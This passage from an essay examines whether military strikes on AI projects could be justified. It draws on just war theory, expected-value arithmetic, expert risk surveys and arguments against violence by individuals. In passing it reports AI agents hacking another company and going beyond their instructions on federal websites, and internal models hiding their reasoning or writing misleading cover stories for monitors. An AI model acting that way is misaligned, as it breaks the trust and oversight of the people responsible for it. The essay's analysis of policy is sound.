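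Controls on chips could also achieve much of what bombing would. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC has around 90 per cent of the market for making the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines this requires. AI chips typically last only a few years, so a country that could not buy new ones would gradually fall behind. But an embargo doesn't stop a company from using the chips it already has. Developers also keep learning to do more with the same computing power, and China is building its own supply chain.

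Some AI companies have slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI paused training in July 2026 after its models hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, one kind of training, while OpenAI improved security and monitoring, and says that the company's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that in late September the company again halted training of its latest models, after its AI agents went beyond their instructions on federal websites. That pause ended at the start of October.

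Anthropic then put off pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that no particular incident prompted the delay and that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, adds that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones.

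These pauses were short, and nobody outside the companies could enforce them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". Competition makes this difficult. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all might be better off slowing down together but each fears falling behind if it slows down alone.

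Some critics also doubt the companies' sincerity. Before its delay, Anthropic had suggested a worldwide mechanism for slowing AI, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range missiles. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to keep going "full speed ahead". The delay is some evidence against this, though a company could wait six weeks and still want to win the race.

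Governments have hardly begun to use the milder options. In September, President Trump agreed with President Xi to share information about AI dangers, but then said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes starting with domestic regulation, which wouldn't require any foreign government to agree first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would instead make the country more resilient to hostile uses of AI, without trying to win the race or slow it down. That may help against foreign armies but offers little protection against a system nobody can control.

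As of December 2026, the premise that nothing milder will work is false. A government that lets its own companies race to build AI cannot claim that it has to bomb a foreign company. Walzer's objection to Truman's case for the atomic bomb applies here too, because the government could first stop the projects on its own territory.

A coalition might later have no milder option left than force, if most countries had joined a treaty and stopped their own projects, and sanctions had failed to stop a country outside it. This is close to the case Yudkowsky and the drafters have in mind.

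### Whether a strike would end the danger

Destroying the leading project's data centres would, by itself, delay AI development by only a few months. In an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Scher and colleagues estimate that even if the United States and China both stopped, the next country would catch up with them in perhaps a couple of years. So a coalition that destroyed every project in both countries and did nothing else would probably gain about two years.

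Yudkowsky similarly argues that shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would not prevent 5 per cent of the deaths, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. He is arguing against attacks by individuals, but the argument also applies to an air force that destroys one data centre while the others keep running. His own case for force depends on there being a worldwide ban to protect.

Recent economic models help to explain why other developers would carry on. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two developers racing to deploy a very powerful AI system. (Tan uses "preemption" to mean deploying before a rival, not attacking one.) In a simplified version, the first to deploy gains a prize *V* and the second gets *S*, which is close to zero. Whoever deploys first, there is a probability *p* of a disaster that costs each of them *D*. Each developer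 expects its rival to go ahead if it waits, so it compares two outcomes:

- Deploying first is worth *V* − *pD*.
- Waiting is worth *S* − *pD*.

The difference is *V* − *S*. The harm from the disaster is the same in both cases, so it cancels out, and increasing it doesn't make either developer more cautious. It only means that more of the deployments they choose are bad for everyone. Tan calls this range of cases the "suicide region".

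The model suggests that the effect of an air strike depends heavily on the number of developers. If there are two and a coalition destroys one, the survivor has no competitor left and can be careful. With five, the remaining four still have a reason to hurry. The real race has more than two competitors, so a single strike would leave the incentive to race in place. Tan would instead change that incentive, either by making developers liable for unsafe deployment or by making the winner share the prize.

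The conclusion depends on each developer believing that its rival will go ahead regardless. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose whether to start racing. Cooperation can be stable in that model if the feared harm from losing control of AI exceeds the advantage of being first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also uses game theory to argue that countries could favour a moratorium out of self-interest. Tan predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race. OpenAI's pauses after security incidents are slight evidence against that prediction, although the company soon resumed training.

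Threatening a strike might work better than carrying one out. Under a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), each great power would be ready to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence, so none would try to build it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept that such a threat could slow both sides down. But *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, gives several reasons to doubt this. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles,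 so two governments may disagree about who is ahead.

The treaty's drafters cite attacks on Iran's nuclear programme as precedents for Article XII, but these attacks also show that the effect of force can be temporary. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly the work of the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. Fifteen years later, both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites. A data centre might be harder to replace than centrifuges if a treaty also cut off the supply of chips, but bombing it would not erase what the engineers had learned.

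Delay still has value. If everyone would otherwise die this year, a strike that postponed the catastrophe by two years would give eight billion people two more years of life each. But a coalition that can only postpone it has to explain how it will use the extra time. The most obvious answer is to negotiate a worldwide ban, which it should have tried before the strike.

### Retaliation and war

Yudkowsky tests his proposal on North Korea, which he says probably has around 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would have diplomats tell it that the United States and China were terrified by what it was doing and would destroy the site with conventional weapons unless it shut the site down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, because it must know how badly that would end for it. Even if it might, he thinks other countries should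 not let fear of a nuclear attack stop them from defending an agreement that protects all life on Earth. He wants them to make the threat very clear beforehand, because wars often start when one country misjudges what another will do. For example, he says Hitler may have invaded Poland partly because he took Britain's polite diplomatic warnings for weakness.

North Korea is an easy case because it is weak and the great powers would act together. A strike on a project in the United States, China or Russia would be far more dangerous. Yet the American and Chinese projects are the furthest ahead, so force looks safest against the countries least likely to build superintelligence first. Vice also objected that Yudkowsky was asking people to fear a hypothetical danger from AI more than the nuclear war his policy might cause.

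A government might accept even a serious risk of war to prevent extinction, but it has to weigh that risk against how much the strike would reduce the chance of extinction. Suppose a project has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction and, without a treaty, destroying it leads to a lasting solution only one time in ten. The strike then lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which saves 80 million lives on average. If the strike also has a 5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills a billion people, it kills 50 million on average and is just worthwhile if we only count lives. If the chance of war is 10 per cent, the average rises to 100 million deaths and the strike does more harm than good.

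Suppose instead that the strike protects a treaty with a nine in ten chance of holding. The strike then saves 720 million lives on average, far more than the expected deaths from war in either case. These numbers are invented, but they show why the treaty matters so much, because a coalition that only gains time needs to be almost sure of avoiding a war.

The other side may also misread the motive, because a country that destroys a rival's data centres while keeping its own looks as if it is trying to win the race, even if it says it is protecting humanity. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, warn that if other governments believed the United States would use powerful AI to threaten their survival, they might attack it first, even at the risk of nuclear war. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could reduce this danger by showing that it would not use AI this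 way. Analysts disagree widely about how likely such an attack is. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out a framework for judging when a state might be tempted to launch one.

A strike could also make an AI catastrophe more likely. Countries that feared another attack would have good reason to move their projects into hidden or fortified military sites, where inspectors could not see them and engineers would be under pressure to hurry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think covert sabotage may stop working as projects become better protected. They call the result, in which governments would have to rely on threatening missile attacks to stop a project, "a dangerously unstable situation".

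## Disputed probabilities and the certainty an exception needs

Anyone calculating whether to strike an AI project has to estimate the chance that AI will otherwise kill everyone. Informed people put that chance anywhere from almost zero to near certainty, and they disagree about when the catastrophe would come. Walzer's condition that the danger be imminent would normally rule out killing people over something so uncertain.

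### What imminence is for

The best-known statement of the requirement comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River, set fire to the boat and left it to drift towards the falls. Britain said it had acted in self-defence. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, replied that Britain would have to show a need that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

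Imminence matters because people can often see the preparations for an attack that is about to begin, which gives them good evidence that it is real, and because they usually have no time left to try anything milder. Nearness alone doesn't make a danger worse, since someone who will die next year loses almost as much as someone who will die tonight.

A standard example separates imminence from strong evidence and a lack of alternatives. A kidnapper has locked a man in a cellar and will kill him in a week. The prisoner can't escape or call for help, but tonight the kidnapper has fallen asleep within his reach, which won't happen again. Most people think the prisoner may kill him now, even though the murder is a week away, because he knows what is coming and has no other way to save himself. A leader with equally good evidence and equally few alternatives might not need to wait until the danger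 is imminent either.

But leaders are seldom in the prisoner's position, and they can more easily persuade themselves that their evidence is good than that an army is at the border. That is a reason to keep imminence as the simpler test, even if it has no moral importance of its own.

### A danger with no agreed date

In 1940 British pilots could photograph the invasion barges in the Channel ports, but there is no comparable sign that superintelligence is about to arrive. In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect this within a decade, and that a few think it has already happened. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change much.

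In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, said he saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). But *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026) reports that even the strongest unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field. The danger from AI is therefore not yet imminent under Webster's formula.

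However, waiting for proof may mean acting too late. Evidence about AI could become less reliable as the danger approaches, whereas with most dangers it improves. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Mills's sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. A system about to escape human control might therefore look safer in tests than earlier systems that were worse at deception.

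People who worry about this would ask when the last chance to prevent the harm will disappear, rather than when the harm will arrive. Governments have already used a similar test. A US Justice Department paper on drone strikes, leaked in 2013, argued that a threat from a senior al-Qaeda leader could count as imminent without clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future, partly because the chance to stop him might not come again.

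The last-chance test gives the right answer in the cellar, but only because the prisoner knows that this chance is his last. Nobody knows which chance to stop a dangerous AI will be the last. In March 2023 industry leaders signed an open letter calling for an immediate six-month pause in AI development, and no pause followed. A government that had bombed data centres that spring because time was running out would have been wrong, since more than three years later states can still negotiate. Someone frightened enough could also use the test to treat any long-term danger as imminent, so a government that relies on it has to show directly that its evidence is good.

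### What experts and forecasters estimate

Most of the evidence about the size of the danger is opinion. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them gave a probability for AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent, but some very high answers raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI outperformed people at every task.

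*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament held between June and October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. "Superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future) and experts on various global risks exchanged arguments and could revise their forecasts.

A newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, collects forecasts from similar groups in repeated waves. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the wave of May and June 2026. Its figures are for a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years, not for extinction.

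| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by AI, no date given | 5% |
| Experts, 2022 | Human extinction from any cause by 2100 | 6% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% |
| Experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100, if AI progress is slow | 2% |
| Experts, 2026 | The same catastrophe, if AI progress is rapid | 10% |

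In the 2022 tournament, the median probability given for extinction caused by AI alone was about 3 per cent among experts and 0.4 per cent among superforecasters.

Individual estimates differ far more than these medians do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures of 10 to 20 per cent from Geoffrey Hinton and 20 per cent from Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. Yudkowsky's is above 95 per cent and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's is 99.9 per cent, while others put the risk at effectively zero. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 per cent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

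### Whether the numbers are good enough

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can calculate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from the laws of motion. For extinction caused by AI, there is no record of past cases and no accepted theory that predicts one. That leaves personal judgement, which nobody can check even when it comes from superforecasters, because they earned their reputation on questions whose answers soon became known.

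The 2023 survey gives some support to this criticism. Grace and colleagues asked a different group of respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI. This group's median answer was 10 per cent, twice the median for extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, even though the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one.

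Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that people at a Harvard event on the subject gave an average estimate of 50.5 per cent before it began. They had chosen to attend, and they answered a slightly different question more than two years after the researchers did.

People who give different figures may also have different dangers in mind. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that many people dismiss the risk because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible. He thinks the main danger is that superintelligence would give power to its users and make dangerous technologies much easier to build. If he is right, someone could correctly believe that AI will never rebel and still badly underestimate the risk. A strike on one project would also achieve less, because the knowledge needed to build dangerous technologies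 could spread from other projects.

Even people who have the same danger in mind can reach very different probabilities. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the usual argument into five steps, from the difficulty of specifying a system's goals to people's inability to outwit it. Someone who thinks each step is 90 per cent likely, given the ones before, gets a 59 per cent chance of all five, while someone who gives each step 50 per cent gets 3 per cent. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, rejects the argument's assumption that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, and she calls the claim that AI will destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative".

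Some of the fear of superintelligence may have little to do with evidence. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, compare superintelligence with the Siberian tiger, which people care about far more than the equally endangered sandy blind mole-rat. They think a hostile AI is a "charismatic" threat, largely because of Skynet, the AI that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films, while climate change has no such villain. Using the psychologist Elke Weber's idea of a "finite pool of worry", they conclude that too much worry about Skynet leaves too little for the climate.

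Agar and Vilaça distinguish worry that grows because of fresh evidence from worry that grows for other reasons, such as a frightening film. A cabinet could use this distinction to check whether it has learned anything new since the previous month or has only heard louder warnings. But they offer no estimate of their own, so they can't show that people worry too much about AI overall. They also wrote in early 2025, when they could describe the leading systems as programs that wrote student essays. In 2026 OpenAI's models hacked another company, which is fresh evidence for worry.

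These criticisms show that nobody has measured the risk, so a government shouldn't treat the 5 per cent estimate as it would a measured crash rate. But they don't show that the risk is small, because if the surveys are worthless, they aren't evidence of a low risk either.

### Evidence from inside the companies

In the forecasts from 2026, the median expert thought a catastrophe five times as likely if AI progress was rapid, which suggests that knowing the pace of progress would help to settle the dispute. In November, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, published evidence on that pace. Its staff had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

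Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress on a combined index of benchmarks was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR's staff guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that they also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may tell us little about messier work.

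The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz drew a more alarming conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help, less than a year away. He added that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

The finding makes a short timetable more believable, but it gives little evidence about whether a superintelligence would kill anyone. Suppose someone accepts the median expert's risk figures of 2 per cent for slow progress and 10 per cent for rapid progress. If METR's evidence raises their probability of rapid progress from 50 to 80 per cent, their estimate of the risk rises from 6 to 8.4 per cent. It could not rise above 10 per cent without evidence that AI systems are more dangerous than they had thought. METR's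 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also concluded that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, although the company had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold.

Much of the evidence is also secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Nobody should start a war based on redacted evidence. A government that wants to know more can first take a much milder step, such as the congressional subpoena of Anthropic proposed in a plan that Mowshowitz endorses.

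Mills's report of 24 November is more direct evidence of danger. More than two dozen sources told her that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. These models were difficult or impossible to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

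These employees know things that outsiders don't, and many stand to gain financially if their companies keep growing, so their fear deserves weight. But the sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could be a small minority. Someone can also think a model is too dangerous to release without expecting it to cause human extinction. Even the most worried insiders in the article propose stopping training, which doesn't require killing anyone. Outside the two companies, more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

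### One strike, two estimates

Let *p* be the chance that AI causes human extinction, and *r* the share of that chance that a strike would remove. With 8.2 billion people alive, the strike saves *p* × *r* × 8.2 billion lives on average. Suppose it would kill 100,000 people, and that a worried adviser and a sceptical one each work out what it would achieve:

| | Worried adviser | Sceptical adviser |
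|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction (*p*) | 10% | 0.1% |
| Share of it that the strike removes (*r*) | 1% | 0.1% |
| Expected lives saved, counting people alive now | 8.2 million | 8,200 |
| Expected lives saved, counting 500 trillion future people | 500 billion | 500 million |

If the only test is whether the strike saves more people than it kills, the strike easily passes on the worried adviser's figures and fails on the sceptic's. Both advisers could be intelligent and honest, and both values of *p* are well within the range of published estimates.

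Counting future people is a bad way to settle the disagreement, because the government would order the strike whichever adviser was right and so would have no reason to find out. With Sagan's figure of 500 trillion future people, the strike passes on both advisers' estimates. Even on the sceptic's estimates, any future population above 100 billion would be enough.

A threshold deontologist who requires a thousand lives saved per death would reject the strike on both sets of figures if she counted only people alive now, because the worried adviser's higher estimate gives only 82. If she also counted 500 trillion future people, even the sceptic's estimate would give 5,000, which is above her threshold.

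People argue mostly about *p*, but the result depends just as much on *r*, which none of these surveys covered. If *p* is 5 per cent, the strike saves more people than it kills as long as it removes about one part in 4,000 of the risk, and if *p* is 0.4 per cent, about one part in 300. Nobody knows how to measure a reduction of either size.

The strike could also increase the risk, for example by driving other projects into secret bunkers. Suppose *p* is 10 per cent, and the strike has a 51 per cent chance of reducing the risk by a hundredth and a 49 per cent chance of increasing it by a hundredth. It then saves 164,000 lives on average and narrowly passes. If the odds are 50.5 to 49.5, it saves 82,000 on average and fails. The result, and with it the lives of 100,000 people, would depend on a difference of half a percentage point, which no intelligence agency could detect.

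### Pascal's mugging

Critics often compare arguments from extinction to a puzzle that Yudkowsky named "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In Bostrom's later version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a reward. Pascal thinks he is almost certainly lying, so the mugger raises the reward until even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that he is telling the truth makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Anyone who multiplies probabilities by outcomes without limit seems open to exploitation by people who make extreme promises.

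People who worry about AI can fairly object that their estimates of *p* aren't tiny, since people insure their houses against fires much less likely than 5 per cent. But the case for a strike depends on *p* multiplied by *r*, which is one in a thousand for the worried adviser and one in a million for the sceptic. Anyone who brings in trillions of future people to make up for that low probability is doing what the mugger does when he raises his offer.

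A small probability can still be a good reason to act. Drivers wear seat belts even on trips where the chance that the belt will save them is less than one in a million. But they have road statistics to rely on, and they give up nothing by wearing one. The sceptical adviser's one in a million is a guess, and acting on it would kill 100,000 people.

### The one percent doctrine

The American journalist Ron Suskind named a related way of thinking in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006). In November 2001 American officials were investigating reports that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. According to Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was even a 1 per cent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain.

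The doctrine exaggerates a danger even if we judge risks by multiplying probabilities by outcomes. A 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 82 million expected deaths, and treating that chance as a certainty makes the figure a hundred times larger.

The doctrine also gives contradictory advice when acting is dangerous. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that an AI project will end humanity and a 1 per cent chance that bombing it will start a nuclear war that does the same. The government must treat both as certain, so it must both bomb the project and leave it alone. In practice, people apply the doctrine to the danger they are already thinking about and forget the other one.

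In October 2002 President George W. Bush argued that the United States could not wait for final proof of Iraq's weapons programmes, because the proof might be a mushroom cloud. The United States and its allies invaded the following March. They found no stockpiles of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and more than 100,000 civilians died in the violence that followed. One disastrous mistake doesn't show that acting on a small probability is always wrong. But the argument for invading closely resembled the argument that waiting for proof about AI may mean acting too late, and a government that argues this way again should have to explain why its evidence is better this time.

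### The unilateralist's curse

The danger of a mistaken strike grows with the number of governments able to carry one out. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this kind of problem the unilateralist's curse. If any member of a group can take a drastic step alone, whether it is taken depends on the member who most overestimates its benefits.

Suppose ten governments could each bomb a harmless project, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is about to kill everyone. If they judge independently and act on their conclusions, the chance that at least one of them bombs it is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰), even if none of them is reckless. With twenty governments, the chance is about 64 per cent.

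Real governments share intelligence, so their mistakes aren't fully independent. If all ten relied on the same report, the chance of a wrongful strike would fall back towards 5 per cent, but their agreement would prove very little.

Governments could reduce this risk by acting only when several of them independently reach the same conclusion. If three of the ten must agree, the chance of a wrongful strike falls from 40 per cent to about 1 per cent. If each had an 80 per cent chance of recognising a real threat, at least three would almost always recognise it.

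A government that is sure of its own judgement will find this frustrating, especially if it thinks there is no time to persuade anyone. But its certainty isn't good evidence that it is right. If everyone were free to act on their own estimate of *p*, those with estimates above 95 per cent would act first, whether or not they were right.

### The case for precaution

A government that can't decide between its two advisers shouldn't just adopt the sceptic's figure, because doubt about a danger doesn't prove safety. If it gives them equal weight, its estimate of *p* should be about 5 per cent. Even if it gives the worried adviser only a one-in-ten chance of being right, the estimate is still about 1.1 per cent, which is far more risk than any country would accept from a nuclear power station.

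Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, base a legal argument on this uncertainty. They point out that most experts who warn about extinction don't claim that it is probable, only that the risk is unclear and nobody can rule it out. They appeal to the precautionary principle, which comes mainly from environmental law. Under this principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying preventive measures when an activity might cause serious and irreversible harm. They argue that the principle and the right to life together oblige states to regulate AI now.

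This is convincing as a case for regulation. If a government makes a company wait six months for a safety review and the system turns out to be harmless, people get its benefits six months late, and the government can change the rule. If the government does nothing and the system is deadly, nobody can correct the mistake.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to force. A strike might also cause serious and irreversible harm, such as a nuclear war, and the probability of that is disputed too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long complained that the precautionary principle, taken literally, forbids every option, because acting and waiting both carry risks. One answer is to limit the principle to measures that would do only modest harm. The best-known version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, covers only "cost-effective measures". The people a strike would kill also have the right to life that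 Druzin and colleagues rely on.

### Killing for an uncertain benefit

Suppose a runaway trolley is heading down a track in thick fog. An engineer can turn it onto a side track, where it will certainly kill one workman. There is a 1 per cent chance that 500 people are standing on the main track; otherwise the track is empty. Turning the trolley saves five lives on average, the same number as if five people were standing there in plain view. But many people who would turn it to save five people they could see would refuse in the fog, because the workman would almost certainly die for nothing.

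A consequentialist who adds up expected lives has to treat the two cases alike. Someone who believes in moral constraints can treat the cases differently, because the engineer needs a reason strong enough to override the workman's right not to be killed. The fact that five people would otherwise have died might be strong enough, but a small chance that somebody was on the track seems much weaker, however many people might have been there.

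On the worried adviser's figures, the strike has only a one in a thousand chance of making the difference between extinction and survival. In the other 999 cases, it kills 100,000 people without changing whether humanity survives. On the sceptic's figures, the chance that the strike prevents extinction is one in a million.

A threshold deontologist could therefore require both that enough lives are at stake and that the killing will very probably save them. Without the second requirement, a bigger catastrophe can always make up for weaker evidence. Primoratz sets such a requirement when he demands very strong reasons to believe that an attack will work, and one chance in a thousand falls far short of it. Walzer asks for less, since he accepts a wager, but even his maxim allows injustice only when the heavens are *really* about to fall.

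One objection is that demanding strong evidence leads to more deaths in the long run. If engineers faced a hundred foggy tracks and turned the trolley every time, they would kill a hundred workmen and save about 500 people. Anyone equally likely to be in any of these positions would be safer under that policy. The same argument applies to AI. Someone who didn't know where the strike would fall would have about a one in 82,000 chance of dying in it, but on the worried adviser's figures it would reduce their risk of dying in an extinction by one in a thousand, so the strike seems to make them safer overall.

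But on the sceptic's figures, the strike reduces that risk by only one in a million, which makes it a very bad choice. The argument needs a reliable value for *p*, and the two advisers can't agree on one. The engineers might know from experience how often there are people on the track, but nobody has experience of extinction. The victims are also not a random sample of humanity, because anyone can see on a map who lives near the target.

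Uncertainty also affects whether the engineers who build the system may be killed, because on McMahan's account they can be liable only if the threat is real. If the system would have been harmless, they keep their right not to be killed, however reasonable it was to fear them. On the sceptic's estimate, they almost certainly keep this right.

Less harmful acts need less certainty to justify them. Sending inspectors into a data centre or ordering a company to stop training violates nobody's right not to be killed, so a 1 per cent risk may be ample reason to do either. Destroying an empty data centre abroad would need better evidence, mainly because the attack could start a war.

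## Who may invoke the exception: states, movements and individuals

If survival can justify a government in killing civilians, it is unclear why it can't justify others in doing the same. Coady raised this problem in a 2004 article that Primoratz discusses. Walzer presents supreme emergency as a decision for the leaders of states, and in a separate essay he argued that groups without a state can never justify terrorism. He claimed that terrorism is unnecessary in a democracy, where these groups can campaign and protest, and bound to fail against a totalitarian government, which can crush any resistance.

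Yet Britain's early bombing of Germany, Walzer's one example of a justified attack on civilians, targeted a totalitarian state. A police state can crush an underground movement more easily than it can crush a foreign air force, so Britain was more likely to succeed. Walzer could cite this difference in reply, but it doesn't show that Britain had a right the movement lacked.

Walzer also appealed to the survival and freedom of political communities, which he called the highest values of international society. Coady points out that some insurgent groups can reasonably claim to fight for a political community too. He asks why the exception should be limited to political communities, since many people's livelihoods depend on huge corporations and an individual can be "really against the wall". People tolerate the exception partly because it is rare, and each extension reduces what Coady calls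 its "rarity value". So the exception must either extend far beyond states or apply to no one. Coady chooses the second option and condemns terrorism by states, revolutionaries and zealots alike.

The blog post *Oliver Kamm, Yusuf al-Qaradawi, and the supreme emergency exception* agrees with Coady and asks whether the claim that suicide bombing is the only effective means the Palestinians have should be held to a higher standard of evidence than a similar claim by a state. Others can challenge the claim, but it is hard to see why they should hold it to a higher standard, and Britain's claim about its bombers in 1940 would not meet a high standard either.

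### Walzer's concession and Primoratz's limit

Walzer later qualified his position when he reprinted the terrorism essay in *Arguing about War*, adding that a group without a state might be justified in using terrorism in a supreme emergency, but only against a threat of genocide. He thought no recent terrorist campaign met this condition, because the terrorists had been "reaching for political success" and not trying to avoid a disaster.

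The concession makes his view more consistent, but it still favours states. A state may invoke the exception if an enemy threatens to enslave its people, while a stateless people in the same danger may not. Lund thinks Walzer can defend the exception and still condemn terrorism by stateless groups, but a people without a government has just as much to lose.

Primoratz's exception protects peoples rather than states, so an organisation fighting for a stateless people can invoke it on the same terms as a government. He is more tentative about corporations and individuals, saying only that "it may yet be possible" to exclude them consistently. His emphasis on a people's common life supports excluding both, because society carries on after a single murder or bankruptcy.

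This stops the exception from spreading when an enemy threatens one people, but not when the threat is extinction, because then everyone belongs to a threatened people. Primoratz's limit specifies whose destruction is terrible enough, but not who may act to prevent it. A student convinced that AI will kill everyone could claim to be defending every people on Earth. Excluding the student requires another condition of just war theory, legitimate authority.

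### The claim that belief in extinction implies violence

Some opponents of AI regulation say that people who expect extinction not only could make such a claim but ought to act on it. If they really believe AI is about to kill everyone, the critics say, they should be attacking AI companies. The argument has four premises:

1. AI will probably kill everyone soon unless someone stops it.
2. People ought to use violence if nothing else will prevent everyone's death.
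3. Attacks on AI companies or their staff would prevent it.
4. Nothing else will.

Some critics treat the violent conclusion as proof that the fear of extinction is mistaken. Others say that people who hold this fear but stay peaceful can't be sincere. Still others think that warning of extinction is a kind of incitement, because someone unstable will eventually act on the warning.

The conclusion that violence is justified requires all four premises, and someone who expects extinction has accepted only the first. Many people reject premise 2. In the transplant case, the surgeon knows that five patients will die, and nobody doubts her sincerity when she refuses to kill a sixth person to save them. Premise 4 is currently false, since governments have hardly begun to try milder measures.

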